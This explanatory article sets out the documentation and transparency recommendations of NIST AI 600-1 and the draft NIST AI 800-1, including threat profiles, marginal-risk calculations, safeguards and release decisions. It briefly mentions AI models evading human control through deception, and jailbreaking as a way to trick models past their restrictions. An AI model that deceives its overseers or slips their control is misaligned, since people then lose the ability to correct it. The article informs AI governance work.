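# Documentation and transparency recommendations in NIST AI 600-1 and NIST AI 800-1

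## What are NIST AI 600-1 and NIST AI 800-1?

NIST AI 600-1 and NIST AI 800-1 are voluntary guidelines on managing the risks of artificial intelligence, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the U.S. Department of Commerce. NIST AI 600-1, better known as the Generative AI Profile, covers systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and harms ranging from invented facts to help with weapons. NIST AI 800-1 is narrower and addresses the deliberate misuse of the most capable general-purpose models to hurt others. Much of the advice in both covers what a company should write down about its risk decisions, tests and incidents, and who else should see it.

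### NIST and voluntary guidelines

NIST, founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute of the United States. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards (IEEE, *NIST*). Under the U.S. Code (2010), its functions include working with industry and other governments on voluntary consensus standards and giving them scientific and technical advice.

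A voluntary NIST guideline is advice, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. In its answers to common questions about its AI guidance, NIST tells organizations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as apply to them. The advice can have legal consequences only if someone other than NIST attaches them, such as a legislature that writes the guideline into a statute.

### The framework behind the Profile

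The Generative AI Profile is hard to understand without NIST's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write this framework. When NIST released it on 26 January 2023, the agency said the work had taken 18 months and drawn about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations.

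The AI RMF divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets up the policies, roles and culture that the other three functions depend on. Under Map, it establishes the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its users, whom it could affect and what might go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the identified risks, both before release and during use. Under Manage, it prioritizes those risks, commits resources to them, and plans how to respond and recover when something fails.

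NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each of which describes a desired outcome. In Measure 2.7, for example, the outcome is that an organization has evaluated and documented its system's security and resilience. Many subcategories end with the word "documented", so record-keeping is a basic part of the framework. NIST warns, though, that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. It also does not set a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear to reach its goals, so two companies could follow the AI RMF with equal care and keep equally full records but make opposite decisions about releasing the same system.

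A NIST profile applies the AI Risk Management Framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. The Generative AI Profile is "cross-sectoral" because the same language model may be used in a hospital, a bank or a school. NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

### The executive order and the dates

Both documents originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce several guidelines. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) called for a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which became AI 600-1. NIST wrote AI 800-1 in response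 to Section 4.1(a)(ii), which called for guidelines to help developers run red-team tests, including guidelines on "assessing and managing" the safety and security of dual-use foundation models.

The order defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, usually by a dedicated team acting as an adversary would. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to send the government the results of their red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". NIST's testing guidance would have remained voluntary, but it would have determined which test results companies had to report.

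The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024. That day, NIST issued the final Profile, which had been open for comment as a draft since April, and the first public draft of AI 800-1, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that has since been renamed, wrote AI 800-1. Comments on the first draft were due by 9 September 2024, and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society submitted them. The Institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025, with comments due by 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then, an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security had also directed the Institute to issue guidance on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks.

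### Which risks, and whose job

The Profile's full title is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) with the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, and its core is a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST offers one way of grouping them. Some come from the technology malfunctioning:

- confabulation, NIST's word for confident falsehoods (most people say "hallucination")
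- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- harmful bias, and the sameness of output that NIST calls homogenization
- trouble in the value chain, where a developer builds on outside data or models that nobody has properly vetted

Others come from people misusing it, or relating to it badly:

- easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- weakened information security, including automated hacking
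- damage to information integrity, such as mass disinformation
- obscene or abusive content, including sexual images of children and of adults who never consented
- "human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance on a system and emotional attachment to it

Environmental impacts and intellectual property fall in a third group, harms to society at large. Data privacy belongs in all three.

The suggestions are for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use generative AI, and NIST leaves each organization to work out which ones apply to it. The intended readers include, for example, both a hospital that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the model.

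The Profile covers risks that had an empirical basis when NIST wrote it and excludes speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST set this limit because outsiders could see little of the training data and the science of measuring AI was immature, which made even known risks hard to estimate. In applying it, NIST kept CBRN risks on the list but reported that in recent studies, language models gave would-be planners of a biological attack "minimal assistance" beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies covered models from 2024 and earlier.

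A second limit came from how NIST gathered input. A public working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure, and the suggested actions mostly address those four areas. Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, told Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, that NIST had ignored requests from numerous groups for a category on harm to workers and the labor market. She also thought the final version was clearer and more comprehensive in many places.

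AI 800-1 covers a much smaller set of harms than AI 600-1. Its current text, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers only misuse risk, the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. As in the AI RMF, the size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The Institute's examples are developing CBRN weapons, carrying out offensive cyberattacks, and creating sexual images of children or of real people without their consent.

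The guidelines cover dual-use foundation models, a term the Institute took from the executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. A model with safeguards can still meet the definition. One of the order's examples of a dangerous ability is evading human control through deception. A model with that ability could therefore qualify as dual-use, but the guidelines would not cover the risk of it escaping control without a malicious person behind it, because nobody would be misusing it.

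The Institute addresses its advice mainly to initial developers, the companies that first build a model. They know the most about its design and early capabilities, and they decide how to first release it. The Institute also devotes a short paragraph to each of eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores, government agencies and the public. These groups also include third-party evaluators and auditors, and the Institute suggests they use the documentation that developers would keep under the guidelines in their own assessments.

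### Marginal risk

The second draft also emphasizes that its guidelines apply to a model's marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel misuse risk it introduces beyond what already exists. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine or a model already on the market, the new model adds little risk, even when its answers look alarming in isolation. The studies behind the Profile's CBRN entry use the same approach, comparing a language model with ordinary web search.

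Measuring marginal risk is sensible, because a developer that ignored the alternatives would attribute existing dangers to its model. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. The Institute tells developers to count existing models among the tools already available to attackers, so each company's release raises the baseline for the next. A series of models could each add a small marginal risk while the total risk grew considerably. The baseline is therefore one of the first things to look for in a developer's risk assessment.

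### How a suggested action works

The Profile contains just over 200 suggested actions, in tables organized by AI RMF subcategory, though not every subcategory has a table. One row, about records, shows the pattern.

Its identifier is GV-1.2-001. "GV" stands for Govern (the other functions are abbreviated MP, MS and MG), "1.2" is the subcategory, and "001" marks the first action under it. The outcome for Govern 1.2 is that an organization has built the characteristics of trustworthy AI into its policies and practices.

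The action is for organizations to set up transparency policies for documenting the origin and history of their training data and generated data, "while balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". The quoted clause leaves room for a company to keep some of its methods private.

The row ends with tags that tie the action to three of the twelve risks, which are data privacy, information integrity and intellectual property. A company worried mainly about copyright can use the tags to find the rows that matter to it. A line below the table assigns the actions under this subcategory to "Governance and Oversight", which in the AI RMF means management, senior leadership and the board.

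### How a practice works

The second draft of AI 800-1 has its own scheme, independent of the four functions. At the top are seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk associated with deployments.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
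7. Disclose misuse risk management practices.

An objective is an outcome, and the practices under it are steps that could achieve it. Each practice has recommendations, which are points of detail that often decide whether the practice works. It also has documentation items, which are examples of information that could show whether and how the developer carried out the practice.

Practice 1.1, "Anticipate model capabilities", belongs to the first objective. Before the model exists, a developer would forecast what it will be able to do by looking at proxy models, which are models already in use with similar capabilities. The practice's seven recommendations include giving priority to proxies that many people have used and studied, and judging how uncertain the forecast is, given the differences between the proxy and the planned model. Two others are to document the proxy models used, along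 with their capabilities relevant to misuse, and the expected difference between those models and the planned one. A later reader could use this record to compare the forecast with the finished model.

The next practice uses the forecast to write threat profiles. Each profile names a malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how that use would cause harm. One capability can require several profiles. The Institute's example is the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which calls for two profiles because a criminal organization and a nation state might use it for different purposes. Red-teaming comes later, under the fourth objective, and tests whether an attacker could get past the safeguards.

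The main text of NIST AI 800-1 has 20 practices, each with at least one documentation item, for a total of 36. The Profile (NIST AI 600-1) instead lists instructions to record something among its other suggested actions. The 36 items are examples, and developers can depart from them in two ways. A developer that meets an objective in another way can keep a similar level of documentation, including its reasons for thinking the alternative is at least as effective. A developer can also limit what it shares outside the company when the details are sensitive, in some cases showing them only to the appropriate national security authorities.

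## What does NIST AI 600-1 ask organizations to record?

Of the 212 suggested actions in the Generative AI Profile, 37 concern records that an organization keeps for itself and five concern information it gives to outsiders. These counts exclude actions on incidents.

The AI RMF states that records can make a system more transparent, help the people who review it, and make the teams behind it more accountable. The Profile is vaguer about who should write them. The line below each table lists only kinds of work, such as procurement or operation and monitoring, some of which do not apply to every action in the table. Few actions have a deadline, so organizations have to decide who writes most of their records and when.

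### Where data and outputs came from

GV-1.2-001 recommends only a policy for documenting the origin and history of data, and later actions specify what to record. Under MG-3.2-003, staff document the training data's sources, types, origins and possible biases, along with the model's architecture and training process, including training time and hyperparameters (settings chosen in advance, such as the learning rate). Under MP-4.1-004, they document their rules for selecting and filtering data, "to the extent possible". MS-2.11-004 lists more possible sources of bias, including the share of training data that other AI systems generated. NIST is concerned about that share because a model that learns too much from synthetic data can lose variety, a problem called model collapse.

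NIST asks organizations to record the provenance of outputs, so that they can later establish where content came from. Under MS-2.8-003, they use software to keep a tamper-resistant log of each time someone generates, modifies or shares content. Appendix A lists what provenance data may include, such as the model's developer or the content's creator, the date, the location, the sources and any later changes. A watermark in the content can carry some of this data. Detailed tracking could expose the people who used the system, so MS-2.2-002 has organizations document how provenance tracking interacts with privacy and consider anonymizing the data.

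None of these actions involves showing the training data records to anyone outside the organization. That is a little odd, because NIST notes in its description of the privacy risk that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources, which leaves users unsure whether personal information went into a model. Even complete internal records would not resolve that uncertainty for users.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

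A risk tier is a level, such as high or low, that determines how closely an organization manages a system. GV-1.3-001 lists factors to consider when setting the tiers, including malicious use, psychological effects on users, new security vulnerabilities and unequal effects on different groups. NIST also encourages readers of the Profile to use the Playbook that accompanies the AI RMF, and its *Govern* chapter describes a typical scoring method. Staff multiply the impact of a harm by its likelihood and place the result on a scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green.

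Under GV-1.3-002, management sets minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and reviews them when making the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. NIST does not give numbers for these thresholds. GV-1.3-003 is one of the few actions with a clear deadline. An organization planning a highly capable model prepares its test plan and response policy for CBRN and hacking capabilities before it starts development. Under GV-1.3-005, it keeps an up-to-date ranking of identified and expected risks, and under GV-1.3-007 it has a plan for halting a system whose risks turn out to be unacceptable.

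Under MG-1.3-001, staff document the trade-offs, the decision process and the relevant measurements for risks that fall within the organization's tolerance, for example when it releases a model. Organizations are to mitigate, transfer or avoid risks above the tolerance. The record therefore covers the risks that the organization knew about and accepted, which a later reviewer would most want explained. The seven earlier actions under Govern 1.3 never use the word "document", but NIST presumably expects some documentation there too, since people can hardly apply an unwritten threshold.

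MS-4.2-005 also recommends that, if an organization has invited outsiders to test a system or comment on it, staff verify and document how the results affected design, deployment approval, monitoring and retirement. A reviewer could then see whether a red team's warning led to any changes. The Profile does not suggest sending either record outside the organization.

### The inventory

An AI system inventory is an organized list of the AI systems an organization uses or develops. According to the Playbook, a good inventory lets someone quickly see, for example, when a model was last refreshed or how many models are in use. The Playbook suggests naming a person or team to maintain the inventory and listing every system, or at least the high-risk ones.

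GV-1.6-003 adds items that matter for generative AI. An entry would include:

- the underlying foundation model, its version and how the organization accesses it
- where the data came from, including any signatures or watermarks
- known problems, from internal bug tracking or from public sources such as the AI Incident Database
- who oversees the system and what they are responsible for
- special considerations for copyrighted, licensed, personal or confidential material

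GV-1.6-002 lets an organization define exemptions from its inventory for generative AI embedded in other application software. This is practical, since word processors and email programs now include such features, but it also allows some systems to go unrecorded. The organization must at least state the exemptions in its policies. Management and the board are responsible for the inventory, and the Profile mentions no outside reader for it.

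### Suppliers

Records about suppliers may be the most important ones for the many organizations that use generative AI models they did not make. Govern 6.1 and 6.2 cover these records in 17 actions. The actions under Govern 6.1 are mainly for procurement and monitoring staff, and for the third parties themselves.

NIST AI 600-1 recommends contracts that specify who owns content, how each side may use it, and what quality, security and provenance standards apply (GV-6.1-004). The contracts should also let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006). Organizations should keep an inventory of every third party with access to their content, a list of approved suppliers (GV-6.1-007), and a record of changes that third parties make to content, with sources and timestamps (GV-6.1-008). They should also document supply chain risks to spot over-reliance on one source and identify fallbacks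 (GV-6.2-001).

In Appendix A, NIST lists other documents a buyer can request, including a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product) and independent accountants' reports on a supplier's controls. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly advised businesses, in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, to seek missing details about data and models by writing transparency obligations into procurement agreements. A large buyer may get such terms, but a small one that accepts a standard online agreement probably will not. The Profile has no fallback for a supplier that refuses to answer.

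### Test results and the limits of tests

NIST recommends in GV-1.5-003 that organizations maintain a document retention policy that preserves the history of their testing. It does not suggest how long to keep the files. One reason to keep them is that NIST also recommends, in MS-2.5-006, regularly reviewing a system's safeguards, including the reasons staff first judged it safe to deploy. Staff need the original assessment for that review.

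MS-2.3-003 recommends sharing the results of pre-deployment tests with "relevant GAI Actors, such as those with system release approval authority". The Profile uses the OECD's definition of an AI actor, which includes anyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, even a separate company that deploys it. A developer could reasonably share its results with business customers under this action, but it could also send them to only one executive.

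In Appendix A, NIST warned in 2024 that existing pre-deployment tests for generative AI may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to how people will use the system. A high score on a video game, an intelligence test or a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that domain. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards may not measure reliability systematically. Many evaluations use laboratory conditions or fixed sets of questions, so they reveal little about long-term or society-wide effects. Generative AI widens the gap between test results and real use because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the answer, and because people use the same system in very different settings.

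NIST accepts that organizations can use such tests until better methods mature, which is why notes on the tests' limits matter. If a file shows only that a model passed a law exam, a manager might take this as evidence that the model can advise clients. The manager has reason to be more cautious if the file also shows that the exam questions may have been in the training data and that testers tried only one wording of each.

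NIST AI 600-1 recommends recording how tests were done and what their limits are. Under MS-2.11-001, staff use suitable benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure bias and hateful content, and document the benchmarks' assumptions and limitations, including any overlap between training and test data. Under MS-2.13-001, they check whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure and document its bias or statistical variance. Under MS-2.8-002, they keep the instructions given to red-teamers and to data annotators, the workers who label data. Those instructions help explain a result, because a red team told to look only for hate speech will probably not report a security hole.

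The most useful of these actions may be MS-1.1-009, which calls for organizations to track the risks they cannot measure quantitatively and explain why, such as a technical limit or a lack of money. Without that record, a reader of the test results cannot tell a risk that scored low from one that nobody tested. NIST also wants organizations to include unmeasured risks in their estimate of marginal risk, so that those risks are not treated as zero.

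MS-1.1-009 is worded to apply to all twelve risks, but its only risk tag is "Information Integrity". MG-1.3-001, the record of accepted risks, is tagged only "Information Security". A company that used the tags to find every action relevant to weapons would miss both.

### Describing the model

MS-2.9-002 has the fullest list of what to record about a model, with 13 items. Some cover purpose and context, including the proposed use, assumptions and limitations, ethical considerations, and legal requirements. Others cover how data was collected, where it came from, its quality, and which data was used for evaluation. The rest are technical and cover the architecture, training algorithms, training objectives, any use of human feedback to shape the model's behavior, and any later adaptation. MS-2.9-001 adds the results of techniques for explaining why a model produced a particular output.

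Neither action involves giving this description to users, although it seems intended for them and the accompanying line of tasks includes end users. Under MG-3.1-005, buyers review suppliers' system cards and model cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. But no action in the Profile has developers publish these cards, so it relies on them doing so for other reasons.

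A later NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is more exact. It provides templates for public descriptions of models and datasets, and marks fields as required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances. The default model template requires a short description but only recommends evaluation results. The draft also recommends disclosing performance limits if tests revealed gaps that would not be obvious to users, and including a risk analysis if people have already publicly documented harm from the model or a similar one.

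The whole document is voluntary, so a company must fill in the required fields only if it wants to claim conformity. Still, a reader could compare two companies' completed templates field by field, whereas two companies following MS-2.9-002 could cover the same 13 topics at any length and in any order.

### Internal records and outside disclosure

The counts of 37 and five follow a literal rule. An action counts as an internal record if its text uses any form of "document", "record" or "inventory" for something the organization would keep about its systems, data, tests or suppliers. It counts as outside disclosure if it involves giving users, the public or other outsiders information about a system. Neither count includes actions solely about incidents, and no action is counted twice.

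| AI RMF function | Suggested actions | Internal records | Outside disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 10 | 1 |
| Map | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Measure | 72 | 15 | 0 |
| Manage | 43 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 212 | 37 | 5 |

The total of 212 is consistent with *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of governance frameworks that gives the total as more than two hundred. Davis Wright Tremaine reported over 400, which does not match the final text but might come from the April 2024 draft. The draft's action tables ran to about 52 pages, compared with 35 in the final version, and NIST had asked commenters whether it could combine or condense some of them.

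The five disclosure actions are modest. Under GV-5.1-002, an organization explains to users beforehand how interactions with the system work, especially where the risks are higher. Under MP-5.1-003, it considers telling people that they are dealing with generative AI, taking into account the context and the audience. Under MG-2.4-001, it plans how to inform those affected when it shuts a system down, including the reasons and any workarounds. MG-4.1-005 covers transparency reports for internal and external readers, but these describe only steps taken to update the system and so are narrower than a developer's system card. Only MG-4.2-001 contains the word "publish", which it applies to reports on a system's performance, the feedback received and the improvements made, all based on regular monitoring.

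A broader reading would count six more actions as disclosures. They cover terms of use (GV-4.2-001), acceptable use policies (GV-1.4-002), procedures for communicating performance as well as incidents (GV-2.1-001), sharing test results with other AI actors (MS-2.3-003), input to training materials for the public and others (MS-3.3-004), and visual explanations for non-technical readers (MG-4.2-003). The literal rule also undercounts internal records because it excludes supplier contracts, release thresholds and the statistics on policy violations that staff compile under MS-2.8-001. Under either reading, internal records far outnumber disclosures.

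It is reasonable for internal documentation to be somewhat more thorough than public documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz expect this, partly because internal documentation contains trade secrets and personal information, and they point out that the same internal work can serve customers and regulators. Private records may also reach outsiders later. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that companies adopting the Profile's practices might be able to cite them as a defense against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement, apart from any statutory protection. A company using that defense would need evidence that it had followed the practices.

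The zero in the Measure row is harder to justify. Measure contains nearly all the testing, and 15 of its actions produce records, but none of them is a suggestion to publish a result or a known weakness of a test. The Playbook goes slightly further by suggesting that organizations have a policy on public disclosure of impact assessments, audits, model documentation and test results, though a company could meet that suggestion with a policy of disclosing very little.

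### Example: a chatbot built on another firm's model

Suppose an insurance company releases a customer service chatbot based on another firm's language model. It trains the model further on old customer letters, which is called fine-tuning, and connects it to its policy documents so that the system can look up relevant passages before answering. If the insurer followed the main actions on records, its file would contain:

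- an inventory entry with the model's name and version, known problems and the staff who oversee it (GV-1.6-003)
- the supplier's contract and risk assessment, notes on the supplier's model card, and fallbacks in case the supplier fails (GV-6.1-004, GV-6.1-005, MG-3.1-005, GV-6.2-001)
- a description of the intended use, and of illegal uses it can foresee (MP-1.1-002, MP-1.1-004)
- an account of the fine-tuning, and a review of whether the letters and policy documents are accurate and suitable (MG-3.2-002, MP-2.3-002)
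- the plan for measuring risks, the test results, the red team's instructions, the limits of the tests, and the risks nobody could measure (MP-1.1-003, GV-1.5-003, MS-2.8-002, MS-2.11-001, MS-1.1-009)
- the thresholds for release and the reasons for accepting the remaining risks (GV-1.3-002, MG-1.3-001)
- after release, a log of cases where employees overrode the chatbot (MS-4.2-004), kept alongside a separate record of incidents

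The customers would see much less. They might get a notice that they are talking to an AI system, an explanation of how to use it, the terms of use and an occasional report on its performance.

One part of the insurer's file would probably be incomplete. MG-3.2-003 applies to pre-trained models that an organization builds on, so the insurer would need to document the sources of the original training data and how the model was trained. Only the supplier knows these details, and NIST observed that most developers do not reveal their data sources. The supplier could record every detail, decline to share them, and still be following the Profile. The insurer can do little more than record that it asked, unless the contract obliges the supplier to answer.

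## What record of its risk decisions should a developer keep under NIST AI 800-1?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote NIST AI 800-1 mainly for companies like the supplier in the insurer's case. Of the 36 documentation items in the second draft, 19 concern the developer's decisions about risk. These items, under Objectives 1, 2, 3 and 5, cover what the developer expected the model to do, who might misuse it, how the developer planned to prevent misuse, and why it judged a release acceptable. The other 17 cover tests, monitoring, incidents and disclosure.

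The developer writes the earliest of these items before it builds the model, when it cannot yet adjust its forecasts to fit the results. Most record-keeping actions in the Generative AI Profile have no clear timing.

### Forecasts and threat profiles

Under Practice 1.1, the developer records its proxy models and how it expects the new model to differ from them. This forecast can easily be wrong. More training data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but the Institute warns that they are imprecise guides to which dangerous abilities will appear. It therefore recommends considering how often people have misused the proxies and how well their safeguards worked, as well as their test scores. Even a weaker model can help, because any risk it already poses deserves early testing in a stronger one. If the forecast remains uncertain, the developer can test more often during training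 and plan for stronger safeguards. However, neither documentation item mentions uncertainty, so a single confident forecast would satisfy both.

Practice 1.2 recommends documenting the list of threat profiles, an explanation of how the developer chose them and judged that they cover enough, and a plan for updating the list. The explanation is the hardest to write because a list does not show what is missing from it. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1*, a comment on the first draft, called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles. The second draft's new appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks supply some of that detail.

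For chemical and biological misuse, the Institute describes three non-state actors: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also describes three broad scenarios. In the first, the attacker obtains or releases a known agent that could start an epidemic. In the second, the attacker uses a known chemical or non-transmissible agent against a crowd or a large population. The third involves an enhanced or entirely new agent. A developer could put the actors and scenarios in a nine-cell grid and fill each cell with either a threat profile or a reason for omitting one, so that readers can see the gaps. The Institute considers detailed profiles necessary mainly for models that may advance what malicious actors can do. Other developers can usually rely on simpler comparisons with proxy models.

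Each profile should also break the attack into a chain of tasks and state where the model would help. The appendix distinguishes technical barriers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, operational barriers, such as difficulty obtaining equipment, and motivational barriers, such as the belief that an attack is too difficult. A model that explains a laboratory method may remove a technical barrier, but the attacker would still need a laboratory.

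Two groups that commented on the second draft wanted broader profiles. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, recommended that developers consult social scientists as well as technical experts, because a useful profile depends on how criminals behave as well as what a model can do. It also recommended involving independent experts, who have less of a stake in the result than employees. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), expected a significant share of biological harm to come from accidents by well-meaning users. For example, a model might give someone instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. The appendix has only one sentence suggesting that organizations may also consider unintentional harm.

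### Risk assessments and past predictions

Under Practice 1.3, the developer writes a risk assessment for each threat profile. In the chemical and biological appendix, the Institute suggests also documenting further details, including the main assumptions, the evidence about the model's capabilities, the weight given to each factor and how uncertainty was handled. It also suggests collecting expert opinion through structured methods such as the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The record would then note where the experts disagreed.

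The marginal risk can differ between attackers. A state with professional laboratories can already make many known pathogens, so a chatbot may help it little. The same chatbot could help a small group without scientific training much more.

The second item under Practice 1.3 is a comparison between past predictions and the actual impact of proxy models, "when and if relevant and accessible". It is the only one of the 19 items that would show how accurate the developer's earlier risk estimates were. If the developer had repeatedly underestimated misuse, both it and readers of the record would have reason to distrust its next estimate.

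### A 20% time saving and a 25% rise in attacks

The cyber appendix uses a small calculation to show what a numerical risk assessment involves. Multiplying impact by likelihood works reasonably well for a single catastrophic attack, but it is less practical for ordinary cybercrime because a developer would have to model a very large number of separate events. For ordinary cybercrime, the Institute suggests starting with a baseline of the harm that a whole category of attacks causes now, including direct losses, indirect losses such as lost revenue, and the cost of defenses. Some harms, such as damage to national security or privacy, are difficult to express in dollars.

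The developer then estimates how the model would change that baseline. The model could raise the number of attacks each attacker attempts (automation), the share that succeed (attainment), or the number of people able to attempt them (accessibility).

The Institute's example concerns automation. A model takes over a task that currently uses 20% of an attacker's operating time. If one attack used to take 100 hours, it now takes 80, so in 400 hours the attacker can attempt five attacks instead of four. The number of attacks has risen by 25%:

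1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

If the harm rises in proportion, the new total is 1.25 times the baseline, so the misuse risk from the model is 0.25 times the baseline. For a category of crime that costs $400 million a year (an invented figure), the model would add $100 million.

This assumes perfect efficiency. If the model saved only half the time spent on the task, the rise would be about 11%. The rise would also be smaller if existing tools already sped up the task. If a model already on the market had cut the task from 20 hours by hand to eight, an attack would now take 88 hours, and cutting that to 80 would raise the number of attacks by only 10%.

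The Institute warns that even simple relationships like this one are unlikely to be purely linear. The extra attacks might do less harm than calculated, because each new target may be harder to break into than the average earlier one, or more harm, because cheaper attacks could attract more attackers. Developers can try to work out the direction of these effects and correct for them, or use a model that includes them. The Institute also acknowledges that experts don't agree on the best way to model such risks. The 25% figure is therefore much less informative without the assumptions behind it.

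For rare attacks with very large consequences, the Institute returns to the traditional formula, in which marginal risk is the impact multiplied by the increase in likelihood that the model causes. Both estimates come from independent experts or past cases.

### Matching safeguards to capabilities

Objective 2 covers the plan. Under Practice 2.1, the developer records the procedure and criteria it used to choose safeguards in proportion to the model's capabilities, and explains why those safeguards are adequate.

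In the chemical and biological appendix, the Institute gives possible criteria based on how much legitimate use a capability has. Reviewing scientific literature has many legitimate uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. Help with laboratory troubleshooting is also valuable but could make dangerous experiments easier, so the developer might also check that a user belongs to a recognized institution. Advice on dispersing a harmful agent has very little legitimate use and calls for heavy restrictions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to go further and link safeguards to levels of risk or harm.

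Developers can weigh the costs and benefits of safeguards and compare the risk with their own tolerances. The first draft recommended declaring a risk threshold for each threat profile, but the second draft does not. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended that companies determine unacceptable levels of risk before they measure it. Otherwise, a company could choose a limit that its results already meet.

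Practice 2.2 has three items: the safeguards the developer plans to use, given its technical and resource limits; concrete steps to take if later measurements suggest those safeguards are inadequate; and plans for updating both. The fallback steps could include limiting the model to vetted users, delaying its development or returning to an earlier version. Some of these steps only work while the developer controls access, and it has few ways to withdraw or restrict the weights (the model's parameters) once it has published them. A developer planning an open release therefore needs fallback steps it can take before publishing the weights.

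### Evidence about security

Many safeguards fail if someone steals the model. Objective 3 covers unauthorized access, such as a break-in that lets someone copy the weights. It does not cover jailbreaking, in which a person with legitimate access tricks the model into ignoring its restrictions.

Under Practice 3.1, the developer summarizes its evidence on the risk of unauthorized access, including any results from cybersecurity red-teaming and penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into its systems). Under Practice 3.2, it summarizes the security measures it has adopted, ideally with references to the standards it followed. NIST AI 800-1 also recommends considering insider threats, for example by limiting which staff can access the model weights or requiring two people to act together.

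How much security a developer needs depends on its threat profiles. The Institute states that basic access restrictions and user verification can manage many chemical and biological misuse risks, because they keep out unsophisticated actors. A developer may not need the highest level of security for its model weights unless it has identified a well-resourced attacker. Cyber misuse is different because people who want a model for hacking may be able to hack the developer, so the plan may have to account for attackers as capable as nation-states.

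The strongest recommendation under Objective 3 has no documentation item. The Institute recommends that a developer build a model that depends on confidentiality only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access, and that it adjust or halt development if that risk rises. A developer could supply both security summaries without recording whether it ever considered halting development.

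The risk file also needs protection, since it may contain detailed threat profiles and descriptions of weak points. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to add that appropriate cybersecurity standards should apply to sensitive information withheld from the public. Objective 3 covers the model and information that could help someone recreate it, so it does not clearly cover the file.

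### Residual risk and the decision to release

After the tests under Objective 4, the developer decides under Objective 5 whether and how to release the model. Under Practice 5.1, it lists the safeguards it has put in place and summarizes any available evidence that they work. That evidence may be limited, since in January 2025 the Institute described safeguards as often brittle and noted that few techniques existed for judging them under real-world conditions.

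The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed getting better evidence by adding groups to the uplift studies that developers already run. These studies compare how well people perform a task with and without a model. The added groups would use versions of the model with different levels of safeguards. If participants did almost as well with the fully protected version as with the unprotected one, the safeguards would be providing little protection.

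Under Practice 5.2, the developer records the level of access and the assessed misuse risk for each deployment, so one model can have several entries. The Institute suggests that a company might first offer a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities to verified defenders, who could fix flaws before attackers find them. Wider access would have its own entry and probably a higher risk. The Institute adds that the defenders' head start may be limited because organizations are slow to install fixes and some old systems can no longer receive them.

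Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are applied. In the invented example, the model would add $100 million in harm a year without safeguards. If account monitoring prevents half of the additional attacks, the residual risk is $50 million a year. This is an estimate from before release, and the real figure could be higher, because attackers may learn to evade the monitoring or find better ways of using the model.

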